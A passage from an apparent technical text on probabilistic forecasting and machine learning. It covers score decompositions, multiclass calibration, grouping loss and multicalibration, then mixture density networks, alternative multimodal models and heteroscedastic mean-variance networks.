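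Siegert shows that the same terms come from comparing three scores. One is the score of corrected forecasts, which replace each original forecast with the frequency that went with it, here 0.8 or 0.2. Reliability is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the corrected forecasts, or 0.17 − 0.16 for the exaggerator. Resolution is the score of always forecasting f̄ minus the score of the corrected forecasts, or 0.25 − 0.16. The same comparison works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) establishes the decomposition for proper scores in general. Under the log score, the exaggerator has a reliability of 0.04 nats, a resolution of 0.19 and an uncertainty of 0.69.

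Resolution depends on the reference forecast used for comparison. Siegert decomposed the CRPS of forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009. The resolution was 0.079 °C relative to a forecast made from the observations of all 27 summers. It was only 0.043 °C relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer, because summers were getting warmer and the simple forecast already captured some of that trend.

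A forecaster can repair reliability afterwards by relabelling the forecasts, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out. Relabelling does not improve resolution, which requires better information or a model that makes better use of the information it has.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gave the definition that statisticians still quote. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they assign a 30% probability occur in the long run. Dawid liked this criterion partly because it does not require a "true" probability of rain for a particular day, which he doubted anyone could define. People who reject true probabilities for individual borrowers or patients can therefore still ask whether a model is calibrated.

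Dawid also proved a result that he found awkward. A forecaster who follows the rules of probability, and learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, must assign probability 1 to their forecasts being calibrated in the long run. It would be inconsistent for such a forecaster to adjust because of a bad record, since the forecasts already take the record into account. Yet real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so internal consistency is evidently not enough, and somebody has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

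Like Brier, Dawid noted that always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain would pass the test. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, built on this observation and set the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes.

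One of their simulations shows this for a numerical outcome. Each day has its own mean, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is that mean plus noise with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's mean and predicts a bell curve around it with variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and always predicts a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' central 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7.

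For a yes-or-no event, the Brier decomposition gives a precise justification for this aim. If the forecasts are calibrated, each Pₖ equals fₖ, so the resolution is the variance of the forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters of the same events, the one whose probabilities vary most therefore has the best Brier score. Without calibration, sharper forecasts can score worse. In the same town, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 score worse than forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, and forecasts of 1 and 0 would score worse still, at 0.20.

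### Calibration with several classes

With more than two classes the model gives each input a list of probabilities, and there are several ways to compare a list with frequencies. Write fₖ(x) for the probability of class k, and call the class with the highest probability the *top label*. Researchers mainly use three definitions:

- Top label only: among cases whose highest probability is p, the top label is correct in a share p.
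- Each class separately: for every class k, P(y = k | fₖ(x) = p) = p.
- The whole vector: for every list s that the model outputs and every class k, P(y = k | f(x) = s) = sₖ.

The three kinds of calibration are equivalent for two classes. For more than two, calibration of the whole vector implies the other two kinds, but neither of those implies it.

According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), most researchers check only the top label, which may not be enough when a less likely outcome would have severe consequences. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that sorts images into "no creature", "person" and "animal". The predictions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have the same top label with the same probability, but a self-driving car should probably react to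 them differently. Suppose the model makes the second prediction for 1,000 images, of which 900 are empty and 100 show a person. Its top label is perfectly calibrated on these images, even though it gives "person" a probability of zero for the 100 images that show one.

Checking each class separately would catch this error, but not every error. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a model that outputs six lists equally often:

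| Predicted probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0%, 70%, 30% |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 0%, 30% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |

The highest probability is always 60%, and the top label is right 60% of the time. The predictions also pass when each class is checked separately. For example, the top two rows both give class 1 a probability of 10%, and it occurs 20% of the time in the first and never in the second, which averages to 10%. But someone who paid for protection against class 1 when given the second row's prediction would waste their money, because class 1 never occurs there.

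A classifier can be calibrated for every class separately but not for its top label, so the ranking of definitions from weak to strong that textbooks tend to give is only nearly right. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with an example of 40 cases and three classes. In 20 of the cases the highest probability is 0.4, but the top label is correct in only 7 of them, or 35%. The check on class 1 does not detect this because it pools all cases in which class 1 has probability 0.4, including those in which another class has 0.6.

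Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, also object that the usual top-label definition groups predictions by probability and ignores which label was predicted. Suppose a doctor tells some patients that they have disease 1 with probability 0.6, and others that they have disease 2 with probability 0.6. Only 20% of the first group have disease 1, while everyone in the second group has disease 2. If the groups are the same size, the top label is right 60% of the time and the predictions pass, although 0.6 is badly wrong for both groups. Gupta and Ramdas therefore group predictions by both label and probability.

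In one test, a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, sorted small photographs into ten classes. When its highest probability was between 0.5 and 0.6, that probability averaged 0.545, and overall accuracy was about the same. But among these predictions, accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another. The stricter definition seems clearly better, because people always report a probability together with the class it refers to.

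Checking the whole vector of probabilities is hard when there are many classes, because the number of possible vectors grows quickly. If probabilities are rounded to tenths, there are 66 vectors of three probabilities that add up to 1, and 92,378 vectors of ten. Most of these would never appear twice in a test set of ordinary size. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that any test, whether or not it uses rounding, needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes to tell a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated.

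### Grouping loss

Even if the whole vector is calibrated, the distribution for each input may be wrong. Suppose a model receives two inputs equally often. The event always occurs for one and never for the other, but the model gives both a probability of 0.5. The event occurs in half of the cases where the model forecasts 0.5, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though its forecast for each input is off by 0.5.

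Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate this error from the others. Let S be the model's probability for a case, C the frequency of the event among all cases with the same S, and Q the true probability given the input. For one input, the expected Brier score is (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q). Among inputs with the same S, the average of Q is C, so the average of (S − Q)² is (S − C)² plus the variance of Q within that group. Averaging over everything gives

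E[(S − y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The term E[(S − C)²] is the miscalibration, which Murphy called reliability. The term E[(C − Q)²] is the *grouping loss*, which comes from giving the same probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ. The remaining term, E[Q(1 − Q)], is the loss that no model with these inputs could remove. Murphy's version combines the last two terms as uncertainty minus resolution.

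The table shows a constant forecast of 0.5 for two equally common inputs in three different cases. The middle row is Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example.

| True probabilities for the two inputs | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

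Someone who sees only the forecasts and outcomes cannot tell these worlds apart, even though the forecast is perfect in the top row and useless in the bottom one.

High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated classifier that assigns every input a probability of either 0.2 or 0.7. The true probabilities vary around those values and never equal them, but they stay on the same side of 0.5, so the classifier always picks the more likely class and no model could be more accurate.

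Relabelling the outputs reduces only the miscalibration. To reduce the grouping loss, the model has to distinguish cases that it currently treats alike. The irreducible part shrinks only with better inputs, which is why Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split it further. If an unrecorded fact about each case also affects the outcome, part of what looks irreducible is variation in the true probability that this fact would reveal. Aleatoric uncertainty is relative because it depends on the choice of inputs in the same way.

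Their analysis also explains why averaging calibrated models can produce miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose that an event occurs half the time and that two calibrated models each give it a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, using signals that are independent given the outcome. When both models give 0.8, the combined evidence implies a probability of 0.94, but their average is still 0.8, which is too close to 0.5. The average nevertheless has a Brier score of 0.13, against 0.16 for either model alone, because the gain in information outweighs the miscalibration.

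The grouping loss depends on Q, which nobody observes in ordinary data, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound on it. They take inputs with about the same predicted probability and divide them into regions according to their features. If the model gives 0.7 to all of them, and the event occurs in 60% of cases in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the true probabilities must have a variance of at least 0.1², or 0.01. The method doesn't detect variation within each region, so the real loss may be larger. It also has to correct for pooling slightly different forecasts, since cases with forecasts of 0.65 and 0.75 should have different event frequencies. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used the method to find grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the new data differed from the training data.

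### Calibration within subgroups

Dividing inputs into regions suggests a stricter requirement. Instead of asking that the probabilities match the frequencies over everyone, one can ask for it within each of many groups G:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p, x in G) = p for every group G in a chosen collection.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this as *multicalibration* in 2018. Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain that the collection of groups can include every subgroup that an efficient computation can pick out, while earlier work on fairness considered only a few groups, such as men and women. The groups may overlap, so the same patient can count among women, smokers and people over 60.

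Dawid's 1982 theorem contained a version of this idea. It allows a test on any set of days, as long as each day is chosen using only what the forecaster could have known the day before. If the choice could depend on the outcome, a critic could make a good forecaster look miscalibrated by picking only the dry days. Dawid's example is a forecaster who treats each day as independent and forecasts the frequency of rain so far. In the town above, these forecasts settle at 0.5 and look calibrated, but it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet day.

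Subgroup calibration would expose the model that gives 0.5 to both a certain and an impossible event, if the collection includes a group that contains one of the two inputs but not the other. It is only a partial remedy because it doesn't detect differences inside the smallest groups. If half the days after a wet day have a true probability of rain of 1 and the other half have 0.6, a forecast of 0.8 for all of them passes unless the collection includes a group that separates the two kinds of day.

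Checking calibration in more and narrower groups soon leaves too few cases in each. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define over a million combinations. In a group with 100 cases and a forecast of 30%, the observed frequency has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, and most combinations would have far fewer cases. At the extreme, each group is a single input with one outcome, which is too little to check a probability. It seems sensible to choose groups that are large enough to check and whose members would have reason to object to a wrong probability.

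### What calibration guarantees to someone who acts on it

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that there are typically infinitely many calibrated models. Inputs can be grouped in any way, even by postcode or the last digit of a file number, and a model that predicts each group's own frequency of the event will be calibrated. One could object that a property this easy to satisfy hardly matters.

Calibration shows little about a model's knowledge, as the objection says, but it gives people who act on probabilities something that a good Brier score does not. Suppose a resident of the rainy town can pay 1.5 for a precaution that prevents a loss of 10 if it rains. The resident should take it whenever the probability of rain exceeds 0.15. With the constant forecast of 0.5, or with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, the resident takes the precaution every day and pays 1.5 a day. With forecasts of 0.9 and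 0.1, the resident skips it after dry days, expecting to lose 1 on average. The average loss on those days is actually 2, so the average cost over all days is 1.75.

This resident would be better off with the constant forecast, even though its Brier score is worse, at 0.25 against the exaggerator's 0.17. Someone whose precaution costs 3 would prefer the exaggerator, paying 2.5 a day instead of 3. That person would do just as well with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, and would know in advance what the costs would be.

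When a calibrated model forecasts an event with probability p, the event occurs in a share p of those cases. The average loss that a person calculates for each action from the forecast is therefore the average loss the action will produce, so the person can identify the best single action for that set of cases. As a result, acting on calibrated forecasts never leads to a higher average loss than ignoring them and acting on the overall frequency, whereas acting on uncalibrated forecasts can.

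*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the equivalent fact that a model's calibration error, measured with a proper loss, is the most that relabelling its outputs could reduce that loss. For a calibrated model this amount is zero. The average loss to a person who acts when the predicted probability is above a fixed threshold is itself a proper loss, so no such person can gain by adjusting a calibrated model's probabilities, however much they lose from each kind of mistake.

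Silva Filho and colleagues add that calibration saves work when costs change. The user of a calibrated model only has to move the threshold, whereas the user of an uncalibrated one would have to search past data for a new threshold each time.

Calibration covers only the probabilities that were checked. If only the top label's probability was checked, a driver can't rely on the model's probability that the creature ahead is a person. Calibration is also an average over everyone with the same forecast. Suppose a cancer model gives 0.6 to equal numbers of patients with true risks of 100% and 20%. Treating all of them may be the best policy for a doctor who sees only the 0.6, and still be wrong for the half whose risk is 20%. A doctor who can tell the two groups apart should use that information too. Finally, a forecast may not stay calibrated if the frequencies change. A constant 0.5 chance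 of rain is calibrated in a town where it rains every other day, but would be far too high in a desert.

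## Simulated problems with several correct answers

Both 3 and −3 square to 9, so knowing the square doesn't tell you which number was squared. Similarly, in many scientific tasks a cause determines its effect, but several causes can produce the same effect. Inferring the cause from the effect is an *inverse problem*. When the problem is simulated, researchers can often calculate the true p(y|x), the distribution of causes y given an effect x, and compare a model's whole predictive distribution with it.

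### How a mixture density network learns

Bishop proposed the mixture density network for problems of this kind. Its predictive density is a weighted sum of K bell curves, the *components*:

p(y|x) = Σₖ wₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²).

Here N(y; μ, σ²) is the density at y of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The network computes the weights wₖ, centres μₖ and widths σₖ from x. For a single numerical output, the head produces the raw numbers aₖ, μₖ and sₖ for each component. The centre μₖ needs no change. As in simpler heads, a softmax gives the weights, wₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), and an exponential gives the widths, σₖ = exp(sₖ). With enough components and a large enough network, the mixture can approximate any density as closely as one likes.

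The training loss is the NLL, −ln Σₖ wₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²). To see what it does, define each component's *posterior share* of an observation y as

rₖ = wₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ wⱼ N(y; μⱼ, σⱼ²).

The posterior share rₖ is the probability, according to the current mixture, that y came from component k. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score aₖ is wₖ − rₖ, the predicted weight minus the posterior share.

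Suppose a network for the marks on the duck-rabbit drawing has centres at 1 cm and 9 cm, widths of 0.5 cm, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The next viewer marks 8.8 cm. The component at 9 cm has a share of almost exactly 1, so the derivatives are 0.7 for the first score and −0.7 for the second. Training therefore lowers the first score and raises the second, which shifts weight towards 9 cm. If half of the viewers mark each place, the average derivative for the first score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and it reaches zero only when the weight is 0.5, so the weights come to match the frequencies of the marks.

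The derivative of the loss with respect to a centre μₖ is rₖ(μₖ − y)/σₖ². Training moves each centre towards the observation y in proportion to its component's share rₖ, so a component adjusts mainly to outcomes for which it already has a large share.

The mean of the trained mixture is Σₖ wₖμₖ, which for the drawing is again the useless 5 cm. The most probable branch is the component with the largest weight, and its centre can serve as a single answer. That component may not have the highest peak. For example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and widths of 1 and 0.5, the less probable branch has the taller curve. To draw a sample, the user picks a component at random according to the weights and then draws a value from its bell curve.

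### Bishop's two experiments

In the first experiment, Bishop took 1,000 evenly spaced values of t between 0 and 1 and computed

x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) + noise,

with noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Predicting x from t was easy for a small network trained by least squares. Predicting t from x is harder, because the curve folds back on itself. Without noise, three values of t give the same x whenever x is between about 0.41 and 0.59.

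The least-squares network averaged the branches. At x = 0.35, t must lie either between 0.09 and 0.18 or between 0.56 and 0.75. The mean of the exact distribution is 0.49, which could not have produced this x.

A mixture density network with three components fitted one to each branch and switched between them by varying their weights with x. At x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 only one component had a weight much above zero, while at x = 0.5 all three weights were similar. The centre of the most probable component jumped from branch to branch as x changed, but it always lay among the data. Where t had only one plausible value, the mixture's mean was also more accurate than the least-squares network's output. Bishop attributes this to least squares having to fit one curve to all the data, whereas the mixture could use a different component for each branch.

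The predicted probabilities were less accurate than they looked in the plots. At x = 0.5 the predicted density has three peaks, but the true density is flat. The noise can shift x by up to 0.1, and the curve turns back at x = 0.593 and x = 0.407, both within that distance of 0.5, so every t between about 0.15 and 0.85 can produce x = 0.5 with the same density. The three peaks matched the three branches of the curve, but the dips between them were errors. Bishop judged the fit from plots and did not compare it with the exact density.

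The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 long. The two joint angles determine where the tip is, but the arm can reach some positions with its elbow either up or down. Each network learned to predict the angles from the tip's position using 1,000 random examples. Averaging the two solutions always gives a straight arm, so in the region with two solutions the least-squares network put the tip at the outer edge of the arm's reach. Its root-mean-square positioning error on 1,000 new positions was 0.0578. A mixture density network with two components reduced this to 0.0053. Because both elbow positions put the tip in the right place, this error measures the accuracy of the components' centres but not of their weights.

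### Scoring the probabilities

*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) scores whole distributions on a problem much like finding a square root. The output y is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, and the input is y² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Except near zero, each input therefore has two equally likely answers of opposite sign.

They compared four networks. One returned a single value, another a single bell curve and a third a mixture of two. The fourth was a *normalizing flow*, which passes random draws from a simple distribution through a series of reversible transformations. The results on 10,000 test cases were:

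| Prediction | Root mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 2.88 | 2.49 |
| One bell curve | 4.05 | 1.51 |
| Mixture of two | 4.06 | 1.29 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.09 | 1.29 |

The single-value network predicted about zero for every input and had the lowest squared error but the worst CRPS. The flow also captured this prediction, because averaging its samples gave almost the same squared error and CRPS. The mixture and the flow both came close to the best possible CRPS. Without noise, the true distribution would have a CRPS of 1.25, half the average distance of y from zero.

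In a test of coverage, the single bell curve had the smallest calibration error of the three distributions. An interval can contain the right share of outcomes even when no outcomes fall near its middle, so good coverage does not show that a model predicts both answers.

### Mixtures and flow matching with little data

In *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris argue that researchers have neglected mixtures in favour of more flexible models that need more data. They compared mixture density networks with networks trained on squared error and, in most experiments, with *flow matching*. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity for every point and time. Each sample starts as a random draw from a bell curve and follows these velocities until it becomes a prediction.

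One experiment simulated a quantity z that changes at the rate r + z², where r is a hidden number with five possible values. Depending on r and the starting point, z either settles down or grows without limit (the simulation caps it at 10). A network was given only the starting point and had to predict z at 20 later times. When trained on squared error, it predicted a path that lies between these two behaviours and that the system never follows.

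With 50 training examples, the mixture's NLL on new cases was 85.6, against 691.2 for flow matching. An appendix gives slightly different numbers for that size, 87.3 and 665.9, and continues with larger training sets:

| Training examples | Mixture, NLL | Flow matching, NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.4 | 146.0 |
| 200 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 3.4 | −9.5 |
| 1,000 | −5.5 | −12.8 |
| 10,000 | −13.9 | −14.0 |

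These numbers support a narrower claim than the paper makes. The mixture was better with 50 or 100 examples, but flow matching was better from 200 on, until the two were nearly equal at 10,000. With 50 examples, though, the mixture's NLL was still about 100 nats worse than the value both methods eventually reached, or about 5 nats for each of the 20 predicted positions. Both methods trained for 50,000 steps regardless of the amount of data, so overfitting probably explains much of the poor performance on small sets.

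A version of Bishop's folded curve gave a similar result. The mixture did better with up to 200 examples, and flow matching did slightly better with 500. With a smaller network, the mixture still did better with 10,000 examples, so the ranking depends on the size of the network as well as the data.

The case for mixtures is stronger when someone wants to interpret the result. Guilhoto and colleagues simulated a particle that drag and gravity bring to rest at one of three fixed bodies. The mixture learned one component for each body without any labels. When only one body, chosen at random, attracted the particle, the weights did not depend on the starting point. When all three attracted it and the recorded starting points were noisy, the weights were split between components near the centre and close to 0 or 1 further out. The weights therefore showed where each outcome was likely. Flow matching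 does not provide such weights, and its NLL was also 0.9 to 2.1 nats worse.

The last experiment used the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations in which small differences grow quickly. The networks learned to predict the next small change in position from noisy data, and the investigators chained these predictions into long paths. The discrepancy between the predicted and true clouds of positions was 27 times smaller for the mixture than for the network trained on squared error. The mixture's paths still became too noisy over time, and only a mixture network with a memory of earlier positions reproduced the two lobes of the true paths. The comparison did not include a network that predicted a single bell curve, so it does not show how much of the gain came from having several components and how much from predicting any spread at all.

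Guilhoto and colleagues acknowledge that flow matching was the only flexible competitor they tested, that choosing the number of components may require validation or knowledge of the problem, and that mixtures may not suit outputs with very many dimensions or little structure. They therefore recommend mixtures as a complement to other methods. Mixtures are also faster, since they need one pass through the network, while flow matching and diffusion models typically need 20 to 100.

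### Unused components

Choosing too few components forces one bell curve to cover several answers, while choosing too many does less harm. Bishop got almost the same result with five components as with three. Guilhoto and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 16 on their folded curve with 1,000 examples, and found that the NLL stopped improving at about five but did not get worse with more. Most of the extra components received almost no weight, though some overlapped on the same branch, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

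Adding components does not guarantee that training will use enough of them. The derivative for a centre contains the factor rₖ, so a component whose share is almost zero hardly moves. Two components that start out identical receive the same corrections and never separate. Baattrup and colleagues had to set the starting values of their mixture by hand.

Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, measured how often this happens. In their simulation, the output follows one of two mirror-image sine waves with equal probability, so both weights should be 0.5. They summarised the weights by their entropy, which is 0.693 for two equal weights and 0 if one component has all the weight. Over five runs at each of three learning rates, ordinary training gave average entropies of 0.416, 0.555 and 0.413. These averages and their reported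 spread are what we would expect if two, one and two of the five runs, respectively, had collapsed onto a single component and the others had succeeded.

The remedy rescales each update, taking larger steps for components that are wide or have little weight. A component stretched over two peaks is wide, so it moves away sooner. With this change, the average entropy was 0.693 at all three learning rates. However, on a data set of Boston house prices, the new method overfitted and had a worse NLL on new cases than ordinary training.

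The problem grows with the number of outputs. In *Learning in an Uncertain World* (2017), Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues trained a mixture of five components to locate 14 body joints (28 coordinates) in photographs. In their example, one component had 98% of the weight and another 1.9%, while the other three had drifted into a corner of the image. The imbalance probably arises because the densities of all the coordinates multiply. If one component fits each of the 28 coordinates better by one nat than another with equal weight, its share of the example is about a trillion times larger, and the other component learns almost nothing from that example. The researchers could not train a mixture at all when predicting whole video frames. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) adds that mixtures tend to overfit, and that the usual countermeasures make components collapse.

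### Other ways to represent several answers

A network can also represent several answers without a mixture of bell curves. The main alternatives differ in whether they give a density and in how they fail:

| Output | Density | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities over bins | Yes, in steps | Too many bins when there are several outputs |
| Quantiles | Only by interpolation | Probability in the gaps between peaks |
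| Several hypotheses | No | No probabilities |
| Normalizing flow or flow matching | Yes, though slow for flow matching | Probability in the gaps between peaks |
| Diffusion model | Samples, with no simple formula for the density | Many steps per sample |

A softmax over bins treats a numerical output like a set of classes, and the density in a bin is its probability divided by its width. The softmax can represent any number of peaks, but it loses detail narrower than a bin. Putting probability in a bin next to the correct one also doesn't lower the cross-entropy, so each bin needs its own examples. With 100 bins per number, the joint distribution of two outputs needs 10,000 bins, and that of the 28 coordinates of a body pose would need 10⁵⁶.

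In the earlier example with narrow peaks at +1 and −1, the 40% and 60% quantiles are −0.92 and 0.92. If the user spreads the 20% probability between them evenly, outputs within 0.5 of zero get a probability of about 11%, though they almost never occur. Using the 49% and 51% quantiles reduces this to about 1%, still far too high. Quantiles also require outputs that can be ordered, so they don't describe joint distributions of several numbers.

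**Several hypotheses.** Rupprecht and colleagues had a network make several predictions and applied the loss mainly to the one closest to the observed output. With squared error, each prediction settles near the mean of the outputs closest to it. In a simulation of a road junction, a car left by one of three exits with equal probability. A network that made one prediction drew three faint cars in the same image. When the network made three predictions, each showed the car at a different exit, and all three agreed once the car had started to turn.

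This method works for images, but it does not give the probability of each answer. The three predictions could have looked the same even if 80% of cars had turned right. A prediction that starts far from all the data would also never be the closest, so the researchers applied 5% of the loss to the other predictions. That pulled every prediction slightly towards the average and left faint ghosts in the images.

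Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, turned such candidates into a density. Each candidate has a region, made up of the outputs closest to it, and the network also predicts the probability of each region. Their method then spreads that probability within the region, which gives a kind of histogram whose bins move with the input. They prove that this density approaches the true distribution as the number of candidates grows, provided that training finds the best solution. With few candidates, one region can cover an entire peak, and the density there then depends on the shape they assume within the region.

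**Flows.** A flow smoothly transforms one connected bell curve into the predicted distribution, so it cannot split the curve into two separate pieces. Some probability must remain between the peaks, and this false bridge can represent physically impossible states. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) attributes the problem to flows built from a fixed series of transformations and recommends flow matching for distributions with several peaks, but Guilhoto and colleagues found bridges with flow matching too. Smoothness prevents the bridge from vanishing completely, though a steep enough transformation can make it very thin. Given how well both kinds of flow scored with plenty of data, the bridges seem to matter mostly when data are scarce or someone needs the probability of very rare outcomes.

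A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In training, the network is given an output with added noise and predicts the noise, usually with squared error as the loss. Squared error makes the network predict an average, but only over the noise within one step, so many small steps can still take different samples to different peaks. With fewer steps, the approximation gets worse.

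Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, predicted a distribution for the noise at each step of a diffusion model, in one version a mixture of bell curves. On a simulated chaotic equation, the mixture version reduced the CRPS by about a sixth compared with a standard diffusion model. The standard model's 95% intervals contained only 84% of the outcomes, while the mixture version's intervals were too wide and contained practically all of them. They found that the best distribution varied between tasks, and they offer no rule for choosing it in advance.

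### From simulated to real data

Even if a method recovers a known distribution in a simulation, real data may not have a distribution of that form. The choice of simulation can also favour one method. In the experiment with the hidden number r, each starting point leads to one of five paths, with bell-shaped noise added. The true distribution is therefore a mixture of five bell curves, which is the kind of distribution a mixture density network assumes.

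Mixtures do less well in more realistic simulations. Dumbre and Dube (2026), in *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse*, used 10.8 million examples from a detailed simulation of a particle detector. Their networks predicted four properties of a jet, the spray of particles that the detector records, from the particle that caused it. A mixture and flow matching had almost the same CRPS on individual cases. But when pooled over all cases, the mixture's predictions matched the overall distribution of every property less accurately than flow matching's did.

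In the pooled comparison, a sampler that ignored the input and drew from the overall distribution did better than the mixture on all four properties, so this comparison is not enough by itself. Only the scores on individual cases showed that the mixture had learned to use the input.

With real data, investigators can still compare the NLL of different models on new cases. On the Boston house prices, Chen and colleagues found an NLL of −0.67 for an ordinary mixture and −0.22 for a single bell curve trained with a modified loss. The mixture's lower NLL means it predicted prices better, but it does not show that a house has several distinct correct prices, because several bell curves can also combine into a single lopsided peak or a single peak with a few extreme values.

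## Learning how noisy the observations are

House-price data contain one price for each house and don't record how much that price might have varied. Most data sets are like this. A mean-variance network, which outputs the centre and width of one bell curve for each input, can still learn the width from such data. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) introduced the method, and its loss is still the standard one.

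### A noise level without labels

Nix and Weigend treat each recorded value as an unknown function of the input plus noise, and let the variance of the noise depend on the input too. (Statisticians call such noise *heteroscedastic*.) If the network predicts a mean μ(x) and a variance v(x), the NLL of an observed value y is, apart from a constant,

½ ln v(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2v(x)).

The first term penalises a wide curve, whatever the error. The second penalises errors, and does so more heavily when the curve is narrow. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is

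(v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²),

which is negative when v is smaller than the squared residual and positive when it is larger. Training therefore moves the variance towards the squared residual. Averaged over all the outcomes that an input x could have, the derivative is zero when

v(x) = E[(y − μ(x))² | x].

The best variance is the expected squared residual. If μ(x) is the true mean, that is the variance of the noise.

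Suppose the network predicts 20 °C for the water bath and the thermometer shows 19.6, 20.3 and 20.1. The squared residuals are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, and each reading moves v towards its squared residual. Over many readings, v settles near the average squared residual, which for this bath is 0.25. Few real inputs repeat, but a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the variance it learns at one input is roughly an average of the squared residuals at nearby inputs. Nix and Weigend describe this as inventing a target, because the variance output trains as if the squared errors were its labels.

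They tested the method on a simulated curve with known noise, using 1,000 training points and 100,000 new ones. The NLL on the new points was 0.88 with a single width for all inputs and 0.46 with a width learned for each input, close to the 0.44 obtained with the true mean and variance. About 67% of the errors were smaller than one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for an exact bell curve. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of only 0.55 with the size of the individual errors, but the true noise level reached only 0.58, because an individual error can be small by chance even where the noise is high.

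### What the width describes

The predicted distribution describes the next recorded value, including the meter's error. For the thermometer, a standard deviation of 0.5 °C describes where the next reading will probably fall. It doesn't mean the bath's temperature is uncertain by that much.

Finding the distribution of the underlying quantity requires knowing the meter's error from another source. *Determination of the HERA coherent diffractive J/ψ production cross section* (2025), a particle physics paper, replaces v in the loss with the sum of the known experimental variance and a learned variance. If a thermometer's error has a variance of 0.25 and its readings in an unregulated bath have a variance of 0.34, the learned variance should be 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The data determine only the sum, so a wrong figure for the meter's error also makes the learned variance wrong.

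In other applications, the goal is to learn the instrument's noise. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) trains a network to predict the light spectrum of a fusion plasma, with a separate variance for each channel, without labeling the noise in advance. The variances are meant to capture shot noise, the random variation in how many photons arrive, which has sharp spikes at the edges of the spectrum's features.

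### When training treats errors as noise

The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/v. For the same error, the derivative is therefore 10,000 times smaller at a point with a predicted standard deviation of 1 than at a point with a predicted standard deviation of 0.01.

This weighting helps if the predicted variances are right, because noisy points contain less information about the mean. In Nix and Weigend's simulation, training the mean and variance together at the end reduced the squared error on new points by about 4%. *Halo* (2026) reports that learning the variance also improves point forecasts of time series.

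Early in training, however, a residual can be large because the network has not learned the function yet. The predicted variance then grows to match the residual, so the network learns even less from that point. Nix and Weigend warned of this in 1994, and Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed how severe it can be in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*.

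Seitzer and colleagues used as an example a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates, but the same network trained on the negative log-likelihood was still stuck on a poor fit after 10 million. They tried other optimizers, and none brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

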